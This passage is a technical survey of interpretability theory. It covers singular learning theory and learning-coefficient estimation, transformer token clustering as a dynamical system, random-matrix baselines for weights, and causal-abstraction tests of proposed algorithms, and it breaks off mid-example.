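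Neural networks are *singular*, which means not regular. For example, scaling an attention head's query matrix up and its key matrix down by the same factor doesn't change the loss, so the best parameters form at least a curve. If all the weights out of a neuron are zero, the weights into it can take any value without changing the loss. Minima like these, where the loss stays flat in some directions, are *degenerate*. The Fisher matrix has zero eigenvalues there, so it has no inverse, and classical formulas that use the inverse fail.

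The smallest example has two parameters, a and b, and predicts y = abx. If the right answer is always 0, the loss is proportional to a²b², which is zero whenever a or b is zero. The best parameters form two lines that cross at the origin, and a quadratic bowl can't approximate the loss near that point.

### The learning coefficient

Let V(ε) be the volume of the parameters near a minimum whose loss is within ε of the lowest value. As ε shrinks towards zero,

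V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

where c is a constant, λ is the *learning coefficient* and m is a whole number called the multiplicity. If m = 1, the logarithm drops out. When V counts only parameters around one particular minimum, λ is the *local* learning coefficient.

| Loss | Parameters with loss below ε | Volume | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| w² | from −√ε to √ε | 2ε^(1/2) | 1/2 |
| w⁴ | from −ε^(1/4) to ε^(1/4) | 2ε^(1/4) | 1/4 |
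| w₁² + w₂² | a disc of radius √ε | πε | 1 |
| w₁², with w₂ unused | a strip of width 2√ε | proportional to ε^(1/2) | 1/2 |

Dividing the tolerance by 100 divides the disc's area by 100, the length of the interval for w² by 10, and the length of the interval for w⁴ by only about 3. In these examples, each direction adds 1/2 to λ if the loss rises quadratically along it, 1/4 if the loss rises like a fourth power, and nothing if the loss stays flat. A regular model with d parameters has λ = d/2, so 2λ acts as an effective number of parameters.

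The contributions from each direction do not add up for a²b². If a and b lie between −1 and 1, the area with a²b² below ε is 4√ε(1 + ½ log(1/ε)), so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. We can find this area by direct integration, but a network's best parameters may form sets that cross and touch in far more complicated ways. Algebraic geometry can handle these sets. In 1964, Hironaka proved that a change of coordinates can always turn the loss near each point into a product of powers, like a²b², times a factor that is never zero. The volume law follows from this *resolution of singularities*, as Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) explain in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*.

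The method also works on the disc. Set w₁ = u and w₂ = uv. The loss becomes u²(1 + v²), and a small area dw₁dw₂ becomes |u| du dv. When the loss is below ε, |u| is at most about √ε. Integrating |u| over that range gives an area proportional to ε, so λ = 1 as before.

Algebraic geometers already knew λ as the *real log canonical threshold*, as Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) note in *The Local Learning Coefficient*. The theorem guarantees that λ exists but does not make it easy to calculate, and nobody has an exact value for a large transformer. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) derives exact values for shallow networks with quadratic neurons, while *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) gives only upper bounds for the three-layer networks it studies.

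### Why more data favours a more complicated solution

A Bayesian learner starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution over parameters, and updates it to a *posterior* after seeing n examples. The posterior probability of a region of parameters is proportional to exp(−F), where F is the region's *free energy*. Watanabe's formula for it is, to leading order,

F ≈ nL + λ log n

where L is the average loss at the region's best point. The first term measures how badly that point fits the data. The second comes from the volume law. A parameter whose loss exceeds the minimum by much more than 1/n makes the n examples far less likely, so it contributes little to the posterior. The parameters that remain have a volume of about (1/n)^λ, and the negative logarithm of this is λ log n.

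Since nL grows faster than λ log n, a small data set favours a simple solution with low λ, and a large one favours an accurate solution even if its λ is higher. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) gives λ and L for two solutions of a network that stores six features in two dimensions. A pentagon that leaves one feature out has λ = 7 and L = 0.06874, while a hexagon with all six has λ = 8.5 and L = 0.04819. The hexagon's λ is 1.5 higher because it fixes three more parameters, two for the sixth feature's direction and one for its bias.

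| Examples n | F for the pentagon | F for the hexagon |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 39.1 | 44.0 |
| 445 | 73.3 | 73.3 |
| 1,000 | 117.1 | 106.9 |

At 100 examples, the pentagon is about 130 times as probable as the hexagon. At 1,000, the hexagon is about 27,000 times as probable as the pentagon, so the posterior moves quite suddenly from one arrangement to the other. The full formula has further terms that grow more slowly or stay bounded, so the actual switch may come well before or after 445 examples.

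The λ log n term is also a description length. Urdshals and colleagues prove that n examples can be sent with a two-part code that is longer than the best possible code by λ log n, to leading order. The code uses fewer bits to specify solutions that occupy more of the parameter space.

### Estimating λ by sampling

Measuring a volume in millions of dimensions is impossible in practice, so researchers estimate λ from the loss at random points near the trained parameters w*. They draw parameters w with probability proportional to

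exp(−nβ ℓ(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²)

where ℓ is the loss on the data, β sets how strongly the sampler prefers low loss, and γ keeps it close to w*. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ (average of ℓ(w) − ℓ(w*)).

If the sampler easily finds other parameters with low loss, the average is small and so is λ̂. We can check the formula on the first two examples, leaving out the γ term. With loss w², the samples follow a bell curve in which w² averages 1/(2nβ), so λ̂ = 1/2. With loss w⁴, the average loss is 1/(4nβ), so λ̂ = 1/4.

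The usual sampler for a network is *stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics* (SGLD). Each step moves the parameters down the gradient of the loss, pulls them back towards w* and adds random noise.

### Stages in a small language model

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) applied this estimator throughout the training of a two-layer, attention-only language model with about three million parameters. They divided training into stages at the points where the curve of λ̂ flattened, then looked for changes in the model during each stage.

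| Training steps | Change in the model |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | learns which token tends to follow which |
| 900–6,500 | learns common sequences of three or four tokens and begins to use position |
| 6,500–8,500 | forms previous-token heads |
| 8,500–17,000 | forms induction heads and starts to learn from context |
| after 17,000 | none found |

The right-hand column is based on measurements that do not use λ̂. For example, at the end of the first stage, the model's predictions were closest to a table of token pairs, and at the end of the fourth, the attention of two second-layer heads matched the induction pattern. Training runs from other random starts went through similar stages. Researchers can use λ̂ without knowing the finished algorithm, unlike the progress measures of Nanda and colleagues for modular addition.

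The match is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be, because the team chose the measurements after finding the boundaries, and a model that is learning quickly changes in many ways at once. Hoogland and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and say future work should try to establish a causal connection. They also trained a transformer with about 50,000 parameters to perform linear regression from examples in its context. In that model, λ̂ fell during two late stages, while many of the weights in the final normalisation layer went to zero. Standard measures of curvature did not show clear boundaries there.

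### One head at a time

A single number for the whole model cannot show which part is changing. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) therefore varies one head's weights at a time while holding the rest fixed. This gives one curve for each of the 16 heads in the same kind of three-million-parameter model.

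The curves started out alike and then separated. When a clustering algorithm grouped them by shape, the groups matched the head types the team had identified from attention patterns and ablations. In the second layer, λ̂ was low for heads that followed a simple rule, such as induction or bracket matching, and high for heads that had memorised many common token sequences. One would expect this if λ̂ measures how much information a head stores.

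The team ran a sharper test by changing the data on which they measured the loss. The two induction heads had almost identical values on ordinary text, but one had a much higher value on computer code. The team predicted that this head specialised in patterns common in code. When they ablated each head, the examples worst affected by removing this one contained more punctuation and special characters than those for the other head.

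### How heads respond to different data

*Susceptibilities* carry this idea further by asking how a part of the network would respond if one token became slightly more common in the training data. The derivative looks as if it would require retraining, but a standard result from statistical physics turns it into a covariance over the samples already drawn. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, define the susceptibility of component C to token y after context x as

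χ = −Cov(φ, ℓₓᵧ − L)

where φ is the rise in overall loss L when only C's weights move, and ℓₓᵧ is the loss on that one token.

Suppose the sampler draws two settings of a head's weights equally often. The first leaves everything unchanged. The second raises the overall loss by 0.1 and the loss on one token by 0.5, which is 0.4 more than the overall increase. The covariance between (0, 0.1) and (0, 0.4) is 0.01, so χ = −0.01. Damaging the head raises the loss on this token more than the overall loss, which suggests that the head helps to predict the token. If the damage had instead lowered the token's loss by 0.3, χ would be +0.01, which suggests that the head makes the token harder to predict.

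Baker and colleagues computed these numbers for many tokens and every head in a three-million-parameter model, then applied principal component analysis. The first component was nearly the same for all heads and mostly separated the beginnings of words from their ends. In four separately trained models, the second component had one sign for every head in the known induction circuit and the opposite sign for all other heads. Earlier work had identified that circuit by other means, so the match is an independent check.

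But the second component explained only 1.8% of the variance in the first layer and 0.4% in the second layer. Without the earlier work, it might have been hard to know that such a small component mattered. Susceptibilities also correlated very little with the effect of ablating a head on the same tokens. They therefore contain different information from ablations, but this also means ablations do not confirm them token by token.

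Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, studied Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters. They measured each head's susceptibility for each of 780,000 tokens in context, then grouped tokens with similar susceptibilities into 510 clusters. One cluster contains left brackets that open a multiple-choice option, and another contains left brackets that follow a function name. About half of the clusters matched a sparse autoencoder feature from a larger model in the same family, and the clusters remained coherent in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Like a dictionary of sparse features, the clusters show which distinctions the model responds to, but not how its heads make those distinctions.

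### Changing a larger model through its data

If susceptibilities predict how data affect a model, one can also work backwards from a desired change to the data that would produce it. Wang and Murfet (2026) call this *Patterning* and tried it on small models. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) applied it to a nine-billion-parameter reward model based on Google's Gemma 2. Reward models score a chatbot's answers, and many overrate long or heavily formatted ones.

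The team computed a matrix χ̂ whose entries estimate how giving more weight to each of 74,508 training examples would change the loss on easy, normal and hard test questions. In the hard questions, the correct answer is the plainer one. They chose a target dμ that raised the loss on easy questions and lowered it on hard ones, and gave example j the weight

1 + α(χ̂⁺dμ)ⱼ

where χ̂⁺ is the pseudo-inverse, a standard substitute for the inverse of a non-square matrix, and α sets the strength. They then retrained the model on the reweighted data.

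| Test | Original accuracy (%) | After reweighting (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 87.6 | 73.6 |
| Normal questions | 70.6 | 69.1 |
| Hard questions | 42.4 | 56.6 |
| A second benchmark, RewardBench 2 | 77.4 | 76.0 |

Reweighting by length alone did much worse, so the susceptibilities contributed more than a simple rule could. The same weights also reduced the bias in Gemma models with 2 billion and 27 billion parameters. But they had a severe side effect, a 44-point drop in accuracy on easy safety questions where the model should prefer an answer to a refusal. The team traced most of this drop to a small class of training examples, and an ablation supported their explanation.

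The hard-question result is partly due to using the same benchmark to define the target and measure success. More importantly for interpretability, the procedure doesn't identify the heads or features that made the model favour long answers. The experiment supports using susceptibilities to trace behaviour to data, but it doesn't show that they can find the algorithm that produces the behaviour.

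### Training is not Bayesian inference

The free energy formula describes a posterior over all parameters, but gradient descent follows one path from one starting point. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) treats Bayesian learning and gradient descent as separate learning methods and notes that Bayesian learning is better understood for singular models. Other theories of training, such as the "learning mechanics" that Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) advocate in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, start from the gradient updates.

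Hoogland and colleagues use the Bayesian theory only as an analogy. In the theory's standard examples, a learner moves to a solution with lower loss and higher λ. In their language model, however, the estimate λ̂ fell while previous-token heads were forming. A lower λ at the same loss would also reduce the free energy, but they consider a full explanation an open problem.

Chen and colleagues found support for the analogy in small autoencoders, which switched abruptly between arrangements of features under both Bayesian inference and gradient descent, with λ̂ jumping at the same moments. Also, λ̂ describes the loss around a trained network regardless of how training reached it. That justifies using λ̂ as a measurement, but it gives no reason to expect a transformer to change its solution when the free energy formula predicts that a Bayesian learner would.

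### How much depends on the sampler?

The value of λ is a limit as ε goes to zero, while a sampler works at a finite distance from w*. For a direction with curvature μ, in which the loss rises as ½μw², the estimate is

½ · nβμ / (nβμ + γ).

Every such direction should add 1/2, but with nβ = 1,000 and γ = 100, a direction with μ = 1 adds 0.45 and one with μ = 0.01 adds only 0.05. The choice of nβ and γ therefore determines which directions count.

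*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) examined this in Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters. With standard settings, the sampler moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so it was no longer exploring the solution that training had found. When γ was strong enough to prevent this, the estimate depended almost entirely on γ. When Ji and colleagues restricted the samples to parameters that preserved the predictions, the curvatures ranged continuously from large to small, and the count kept growing as they increased nβ, without settling.

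Within that region, the loss was also almost quadratic. At one representative setting, the fourth-power correction was typically 0.03% of the estimate. Nearly all of λ̂ could therefore have come from the eigenvalues of the Fisher matrix, which require only ordinary linear algebra. This suggests that the more elaborate geometry contributes little at the scale researchers can measure, though it doesn't contradict resolution of singularities, which concerns the limit as ε approaches zero. A sampler that moved farther did detect some of the growth beyond the quadratic part, which may be why Hoogland and colleagues saw stages that curvature alone did not reveal.

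Others had raised related concerns. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) criticises the sampler for its "ad-hoc localizing term" and for needing many passes through the data. In *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, Urdshals and Urdshals (2025) chose γ so that the samples would cover the whole minimum without reaching neighbouring minima, but this is difficult to verify in a large model. Baker and colleagues call the effect of sampler settings on susceptibilities "poorly understood".

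Proponents reply that comparisons can be reliable even if absolute values are not. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues say that they cannot guarantee the accuracy of λ̂ in transformers, but have reason to trust its ranking of heads. Urdshals and colleagues offer compression as an independent check. They measured how coarsely they could round the weights of Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters before the loss rose by a fixed amount. Models with a higher λ̂ tended to tolerate less compression, and the relation was nearly linear for much of training. This shows that λ̂ tracks something useful, but it is weaker evidence that λ̂ approximates the true λ, because rounding and sampling both measure how much the loss rises when the weights move by a finite amount.

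### Can a count of free directions reveal an algorithm?

Two networks could have the same λ and compute different things, just as two programs can have the same length. For example, the two induction heads have equal values but specialise in different things. Proponents answer that λ is only a summary of a much richer shape. *Programs as Singularities* (2025) proposes that the geometry of the loss encodes a program's internal structure, so a posterior can favour one algorithm over another that predicts equally well. The paper presents this as a hypothesis for neural networks. Researchers use susceptibilities to try to recover more of that structure, making thousands of measurements instead of one.

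To test the connection directly, Ji and colleagues used ablations, probes and patching to find a circuit of 26 heads and MLPs that Pythia-1B uses to choose closing brackets. Removing the directions that track open brackets reduced accuracy from 61% to 15%, while removing random directions hardly changed it. They then ranked all 144 heads and MLPs by their geometry and by the effect of ablating each one. At the end of training, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.64.

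During training, changes in a component's total curvature also tracked changes in its causal effect, with a typical correlation of 0.51. But the correlation was still 0.50 when Ji and colleagues replaced the component's own causal effect with the model-wide median, so most of the agreement reflected a trend shared by all the components. The count of constrained directions was more specific to individual components, but its changes had a correlation of only 0.09 with changes in causal effect inside the bracket circuit, compared with 0.47 outside it. Ji and colleagues explain that a circuit component often grows stronger along directions that are already constrained, which does not raise the count. On brackets in natural text, where they had not identified a circuit, the correlation at the end of training fell from 0.64 to 0.16.

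## Can a transformer be studied as a dynamical or physical system?

A transformer's weights change from step to step during training, and its activations change from layer to layer as it processes a text. Physicists describe systems with too many parts to follow individually, such as gases, using simple rules for how the parts interact and averages over all of them. Researchers have tried this with both the weights and the activations.

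### Tokens as particles on a sphere

Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *A mathematical perspective on Transformers*, treat tokens as particles and layers as time. Because layer normalisation rescales vectors, they put each token's vector xᵢ on the sphere of vectors with length one. They also replace separate layers with continuous motion, as if a model had a great many layers that each made a tiny change. The equation of motion is

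dxᵢ/dt = Pᵢ(Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ xⱼ)

Aᵢⱼ = exp(β xᵢ·xⱼ) / Σₖ exp(β xᵢ·xₖ)

The attention weight Aᵢⱼ determines how strongly token j pulls on token i. The number β is an inverse temperature. At β = 0 each token attends equally to all tokens, itself included, and at large β it attends almost only to itself and the tokens most similar to it. Pᵢ keeps token i on the sphere by removing the part of the pull that points along xᵢ. The query-key and output-value matrices are both the identity here, so tokens move towards tokens that resemble them.

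We can follow two tokens by hand if we return to separate layers, each of which adds the attention output to a token's vector and rescales the result to length one. Let the tokens start at (1, 0) and (0, 1), with β = 1. The first token's scores are 1 for itself and 0 for the other, so its attention weights are 0.73 and 0.27. Adding the attention output, (0.73, 0.27), gives (1.73, 0.27), which has turned 8.8 degrees towards the second token. The second token turns by the same amount towards the first.

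| Layers | Angle between tokens, β = 1 | Angle between tokens, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0° | 90.0° |
| 1 | 72.3° | 89.6° |
| 2 | 52.0° | 89.2° |
| 3 | 32.4° | 88.8° |
| 4 | 17.8° | 88.4° |
| 5 | 9.2° | 87.9° |

At β = 1, the angle between the two tokens eventually halves with each layer. At β = 5, the first token's attention weight on the second is initially only 0.007, so the tokens barely move.

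### One cluster in the end, several on the way

In three or more dimensions, any finite number of tokens converges to a single point from almost every starting position, at any temperature. The exceptions, such as two tokens at exactly opposite points, have probability zero if the starting positions are random. The proof uses an energy, the sum of exp(β xᵢ·xⱼ) over all pairs, which increases as the tokens move. The tokens must approach an arrangement where the energy stops changing, and every such arrangement is unstable except the one with all tokens at a single point.

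If all the tokens start in one hemisphere, they converge exponentially fast. The attention output is a weighted average of the tokens, so it pulls the outermost token inwards. This argument works for any query and key matrices, provided the output-value matrix is the identity. Random tokens always share a hemisphere when there are at least as many dimensions as tokens, so with 4,096 dimensions the result covers random prompts of up to 4,096 tokens.

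The theorem describes what happens after unlimited time, but real models have a limited number of layers, so their tokens need not all merge. If they did, the model would be useless because it would make the same prediction at every position. *Dynamic metastability in the self-attention model* (Geshkovski, Koubbi and colleagues, 2024) proves that tokens can stay close to an arrangement of several clusters for a time that grows exponentially with β. Physicists call such long-lived but temporary states *metastable*.

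Clusters take a long time to merge because of the exponential in the attention weights. At large β, the time two clusters take to merge is roughly proportional to exp(β(1 − ρ)), where ρ is their dot product. At β = 10, two clusters with a dot product of 0.2 take about 1,100 times as long to merge as two with a dot product of 0.9. So the closest pair merges while the rest hardly move, and then the next closest pair begins to merge.

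The theory also predicts how the placement of normalisation affects how quickly token vectors align. *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers* (Rigollet, 2025) compares normalising vectors after attention with normalising them before it, as GPT and Llama models do. In a simplified case where all pairs of tokens have the same dot product ρ, the gap 1 − ρ shrinks exponentially when normalisation comes after attention, but only like 1/t² when it comes before. The second rate is slower because the vectors grow longer, so each update turns them less.

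Long prompts cause a related problem, because each token's attention spreads over more tokens. Suppose β = γ log n, where n is the number of tokens, and every pair of input tokens has dot product ρ. Rigollet describes a theorem that one attention layer's behaviour changes abruptly at γ = 1/(1 − ρ). For ρ = 0.5, the threshold is γ = 2. Below it, the dot product between outputs approaches 1 as n grows, so the outputs merge. At the threshold, the dot product approaches 0.8. Above it, each token attends mainly to itself and the dot product stays at 0.5. Several long-context systems, including Qwen, scale attention with log n.

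### Putting the missing parts back

The simplified model has one head, no MLP and the same untrained matrices in every layer. It also lets tokens attend to later tokens, which a language model's causal mask prevents. *Clustering in Causal Attention Masking* (2024) restores the mask and still proves convergence to a single cluster. In a simulation of 200 tokens, seven clusters had formed by time 150 and barely moved until at least time 500. *Two-Clustering Regime of Token Dynamics in Causal Attention* (2026) keeps the mask and lets attention change over time, but in a minimal model where each token is a single number.

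With other matrices, tokens may never come to rest. For example, if the output-value matrix rotates a plane by 90 degrees, identical tokens in that plane circle forever. *From Low-Dimensional Chaos to High-Dimensional Dynamics in Self-Attention Systems* (2026) reports that attention can produce recurring motion when the conditions of its convergence theorem don't hold. It also argues that clusters can form without an energy that always increases.

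As Álvarez-López (2026) notes in *Perceptrons and localization of attention's mean-field landscape*, the MLP was still largely absent from this theory. Isobe, Inoue and Imaizumi (2026), in *Training-Induced Escape from Token Clustering in a Mean-Field Formulation of Transformers*, include a simplified MLP and train it, with a penalty on large weights, while keeping attention fixed. They use *mean-field* theory, which replaces individual tokens with a distribution, as if there were infinitely many. They also add a little noise and define the energy with the opposite sign, so that clusters have low energy. For a network of depth T trained to the best possible solution, they prove that the energy at depth t exceeds its minimum by at most

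C(e⁻ᵃᵗ + e⁻ᵃ⁽ᵀ⁻ᵗ⁾)

where C and a are positive constants. Both terms are small in the middle of a deep network, so the tokens must be clustered there, but they may spread out again near the end. The penalty explains why. Attention gathers the tokens without any help from the MLP, so the cheapest way to reach a different final arrangement is to wait until the last layers and then push. Even one step of gradient descent can produce this late escape.

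The proof assumes that the tokens lean towards one cluster at the start and that the training objective is not too strong. In simulations with 64 tokens, the full pattern appeared in all 20 runs at the reference setting. Isobe and colleagues point out that in pretrained models, too, removing many middle layers does little damage, while changing the first and last layers does more. They don't claim that their model explains this, and they have not tested the mechanism in a pretrained transformer.

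### Do trained models behave this way?

The main direct evidence for clustering comes from ALBERT XLarge v2, a trained model that uses the same parameters in every layer. Geshkovski and colleagues ran it on one paragraph from Wikipedia and measured the dot products between tokens. Many were close to 1 by the 24th and last layer, and the clustering became stronger when they ran the model for 48 layers. ALBERT has MLPs and several attention heads, so clustering can occur even with some of the components that the theory leaves out. But most language models have different parameters in each layer, and the test used only one paragraph.

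High dot products can also be misleading. The vectors (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.99, although the parts that distinguish them are perpendicular. Real activations often share a large component like this, and later layers can still use the small differences. A fairer test would subtract the average vector first.

Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, do subtract it, but they use "mean field" in another sense. They take a trained model and average its attention over a large body of text. Let P(s, t) be the average attention that a head pays from tokens of type s, such as "October", to tokens of type t. Starting from the embeddings, they predict the average vector c(s) for each type by adding

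Σₜ P(s, t) v(c(t))

for every head, where v is the head's value map, and then applying the layer's MLP once. They repeat this through all the layers without running the model on any further text. The table gives the average cosine similarity between predicted and true vectors for the 1,000 most frequent types, along with two simpler methods.

| Prediction | GPT-2 | Gemma-2 2B | Qwen-3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
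| Average attention | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Each type processed alone | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Attention replaced by word co-occurrence | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.26 |

The gain over co-occurrence is modest for GPT-2, and numerical instability affects the low value for Qwen. Predictions are worse for two Llama models, mainly because applying the MLP to an average vector poorly approximates the average of its outputs.

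The errors can also suggest which heads to examine. Early in training, Adler and colleagues could replace every attention head in three Pythia models with its average without raising the loss on real text. The models began to depend on more than these averages around the time induction appeared. This makes sense because an induction head has to find where a particular token occurred earlier in the prompt, and an average over token types doesn't contain that information. When the researchers ranked heads by how far each departed from its average, heads already known to support in-context learning came near the top, but so did some positional heads. A large departure is therefore a reason to examine a head, but it doesn't identify what the head computes.

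### Random matrices as a baseline

A corpus average is a baseline for what a head does on typical text. For the weights, a natural baseline is a matrix of random numbers, since training starts from one. Suppose W has n rows and p columns, with p no larger than n, and independent entries with mean 0 and variance 1/n. If both dimensions are large, the eigenvalues λ of WᵀW follow the *Marchenko–Pastur distribution*, whose density is

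√((λ₊ − λ)(λ − λ₋)) / (2πqλ), with q = p/n and λ± = (1 ± √q)².

The singular values of W are the square roots of these eigenvalues, so nearly all of them lie between 1 − √q and 1 + √q. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 1,024 columns, this range is 0.5 to 1.5. A singular value of 3 would be strong evidence of structure. Rotating the residual stream doesn't change the singular values, so this test doesn't depend on the arbitrary choice of coordinates.

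But a matrix can pass the test and still contain learned structure. Suppose training adds a rank-one piece θuvᵀ, where u and v are unit vectors. A singular value leaves the random range only if θ exceeds q^(1/4), which is 0.71 in this example. A piece with θ = 1 produces an outlying singular value of 1.58, but a piece with θ = 0.6 produces no outlier.

In *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Martin and Mahoney found that the weight matrices of small, older networks often looked random apart from a few outliers. In larger modern networks, the eigenvalues had a long tail that roughly followed a power law. In later work that included GPT models, they and Peng used the exponent of this tail to help distinguish well-trained models from poorly trained ones without test data, but the exponent doesn't show what the weights compute.

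In *Small Singular Values Matter* (2024), Staats, Thamm and Rosenow found that some of the smallest singular values in pretrained transformers, as well as some of the largest, depart from the random baseline. The corresponding directions overlapped with important directions in the activations, and removing them damaged predictions more than removing directions from the random-looking middle. This is a warning for interpretability researchers, who often keep only the largest components of a matrix and treat the rest as noise.

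Comparing query or key matrices with the Marchenko–Pastur baseline needs extra care, because scaling Q up and K down by the same factor changes their singular values but not the attention scores. This rescaling doesn't change the product QᵀK, but the singular values of a product of two random matrices follow a different distribution from Marchenko–Pastur.

### A mechanics of learning

Random matrix theory can show that training has changed the weights, but not how. Simon and colleagues propose that *learning mechanics* should explain these changes by starting from the training updates, which singular learning theory does not do. They want a falsifiable theory that predicts coarse statistics of training and of the trained network. They compare learning mechanics to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology, and expect the two to support each other.

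One of their examples is the deep linear network, which multiplies its input by several weight matrices with no nonlinearity in between. The smallest case has two weights, a and b, whose product should equal a target s. If the weights start equal and follow the gradient of ½(s − ab)², their product u = ab obeys

du/dt = 2u(s − u).

Progress is slow at first because u is small, then fast, then slow again as u approaches s. Suppose a task has two independent parts with targets 3 and 1, and both products start at 0.001. The first part is half learned at time 1.3, when the second has reached only 1.4% of its target. The second is half learned at time 3.5. The loss therefore falls in two steps, although nothing in the training procedure changes between them. In larger linear networks, the targets correspond to the singular values of the relation between inputs and outputs, and the network learns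 the largest first under suitable starting conditions.

This explains how a structure forms and predicts the order and timing, though for a network much simpler than a transformer. Nonlinear networks also often learn simple functions before complicated ones, but no single solvable model covers these networks yet.

As a network becomes infinitely wide, whether it learns features that a researcher could find depends on how its output is scaled. Under one scaling, which Simon and colleagues call *lazy*, the hidden activations barely change during training, but many tiny changes to the weights still add up to a large change in the output. Under a smaller scaling, called *rich*, the hidden activations adapt to the data. They illustrate the difference with a network of 200 neurons trained to imitate one with three. In the rich case, the 200 neurons' weights gathered around the three directions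 in the smaller network, so a researcher could read the smaller network's structure from them. In the lazy case, the loss fell but the weights hardly moved, so a researcher could not read that structure from them.

Interpretability researchers often assume that networks learn features, but they have no agreed definition of feature learning. Simon and colleagues call this an open problem, though they say everyone agrees that feature learning requires at least that hidden activations change during training. They hope that studying training from first principles will give interpretability firmer foundations. They also compare behaviours that recur across models to *renormalisation*, a method in physics that repeatedly averages out fine detail to find what remains at larger scales. This comparison is an analogy and does not come from an experiment on transformers.

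Recent work on the circle of months may point to a firmer foundation. According to Adler and colleagues, Karkada and colleagues (2026) argue that symmetries in how often words occur together produce such circles. Suppose that how often two months occur together depends only on their distance in the calendar. Moving every month forward by one then leaves the table of co-occurrences unchanged, and the eigenvectors of such a table are waves, as in modular addition. The slowest sine and cosine waves place the months on a circle in calendar order. This would explain where the circle comes from. But co-occurrence predicted the layer-by-layer changes in GPT-2, Gemma and Qwen less accurately than the models' own average attention did, so the statistics of the text don't fully determine what later layers do.

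## How can statistics and causal inference test an explanation?

Many of the explanations so far are based on interventions, in which researchers changed something inside a network and the output changed as expected. But when Wu and colleagues repeated such interventions on a permutation network that could not have been using the proposed algorithm, the results still supported that algorithm. Causal inference, the study of how to work out what causes what, defines what an explanation should predict about an intervention. Statistics helps researchers judge how easily a wrong explanation could have made the same prediction.

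### Swapping one step of a calculation

*Causal abstraction* treats the network and the proposed algorithm as two causal models. A causal model is a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from others, and an intervention replaces a variable's rule with a fixed value. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if we can match each of its variables to a separate part of the network so that intervening on the variable and intervening on the part have matching effects.

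*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a network that adds three numbers x, y and z. Suppose we think that the network first computes S = x + y and then adds z. We can test this with an *interchange intervention*. We run the network on (4, 5, 6) and record the activation where we think it stores S. We then run it on (1, 2, 3) and replace the activation there with the recorded one. In the algorithm, this changes S from 3 to 9 and the answer from 6 to 12, so if we are right, the network should also give 12.

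Swapping in a neuron's value from another input can distinguish networks that behave identically. Suppose one network adds two neurons with the values x + y and z, and another adds two neurons with the values x and y + z. Both output 6 for (1, 2, 3). If we replace the first neuron's value with its value from an input where x = 4 and y = 5, the first network outputs 9 + 3 = 12, but the second outputs 4 + 5 = 9. The second network can still give the output we would predict if its first neuron held x + y. This happens when y is the same in both inputs, which is 10% of the time if the inputs are random whole numbers from 1 to 10. One success is therefore weak evidence, so researchers repeat the test on many pairs of inputs and report the *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of swaps that give the predicted output.

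A real network may spread S over many neurons, so *distributed alignment search* rotates the activation space and swaps a few of the rotated coordinates instead of whole neurons. It trains the rotation by gradient descent to make the network agree with the algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a more general account of the theory, describes how to reduce a network to an algorithm by leaving out the neurons that match no variable, merging the neurons that together match one variable, and then merging the activations that stand for the same value.

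### Explanations that are partly right

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) ran the addition test on GPT-2-small in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*. They first fine-tuned the model until it could perfectly add three numbers, x, y and z, each from 1 to 10. For each layer, they then searched for a 256-dimensional subspace that held a given quantity. Up to layer 4, they found x, y and z separately. By layer 11, they found only the total. In between, x + y matched better than x + z or y + z, but no partial sum matched on all inputs.

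An algorithm that computes the total in a single step had perfect accuracy in every layer, because it specifies no intermediate steps that could be wrong. High accuracy is therefore informative only if the algorithm could have failed. Pîslar and colleagues also ask what 70% accuracy would mean, since the algorithm might be mostly right or completely misleading.

To address this, they divide the inputs into groups and allow a different algorithm for each. They then measure how many inputs they can explain with a non-trivial algorithm at a given accuracy. In a second task, evaluating logical expressions, single algorithms explained at most half of the inputs with perfect accuracy, while one combination explained 75% and another 88%. However, their procedure forms the groups by picking the inputs on which each algorithm already does well. Without a rule for assigning inputs to groups in advance,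 the combined explanation is partly a list of the inputs on which each algorithm happened to succeed.

### Many explanations for one small network

An explanation is *identifiable* if the evidence rules out all its rivals. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues tested whether the field's usual criteria rule out all rivals. They trained very small MLPs on logic functions such as XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, then searched through the possible explanations.

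An invented network shows how two explanations can fit. It has inputs a and b, two neurons

n₁ = ReLU(a + b) and n₂ = ReLU(a + b − ½),

and the output 3n₁ − 4n₂, which counts as "on" above ½.

| Inputs equal to 1 | n₁ | n₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| one | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| both | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |

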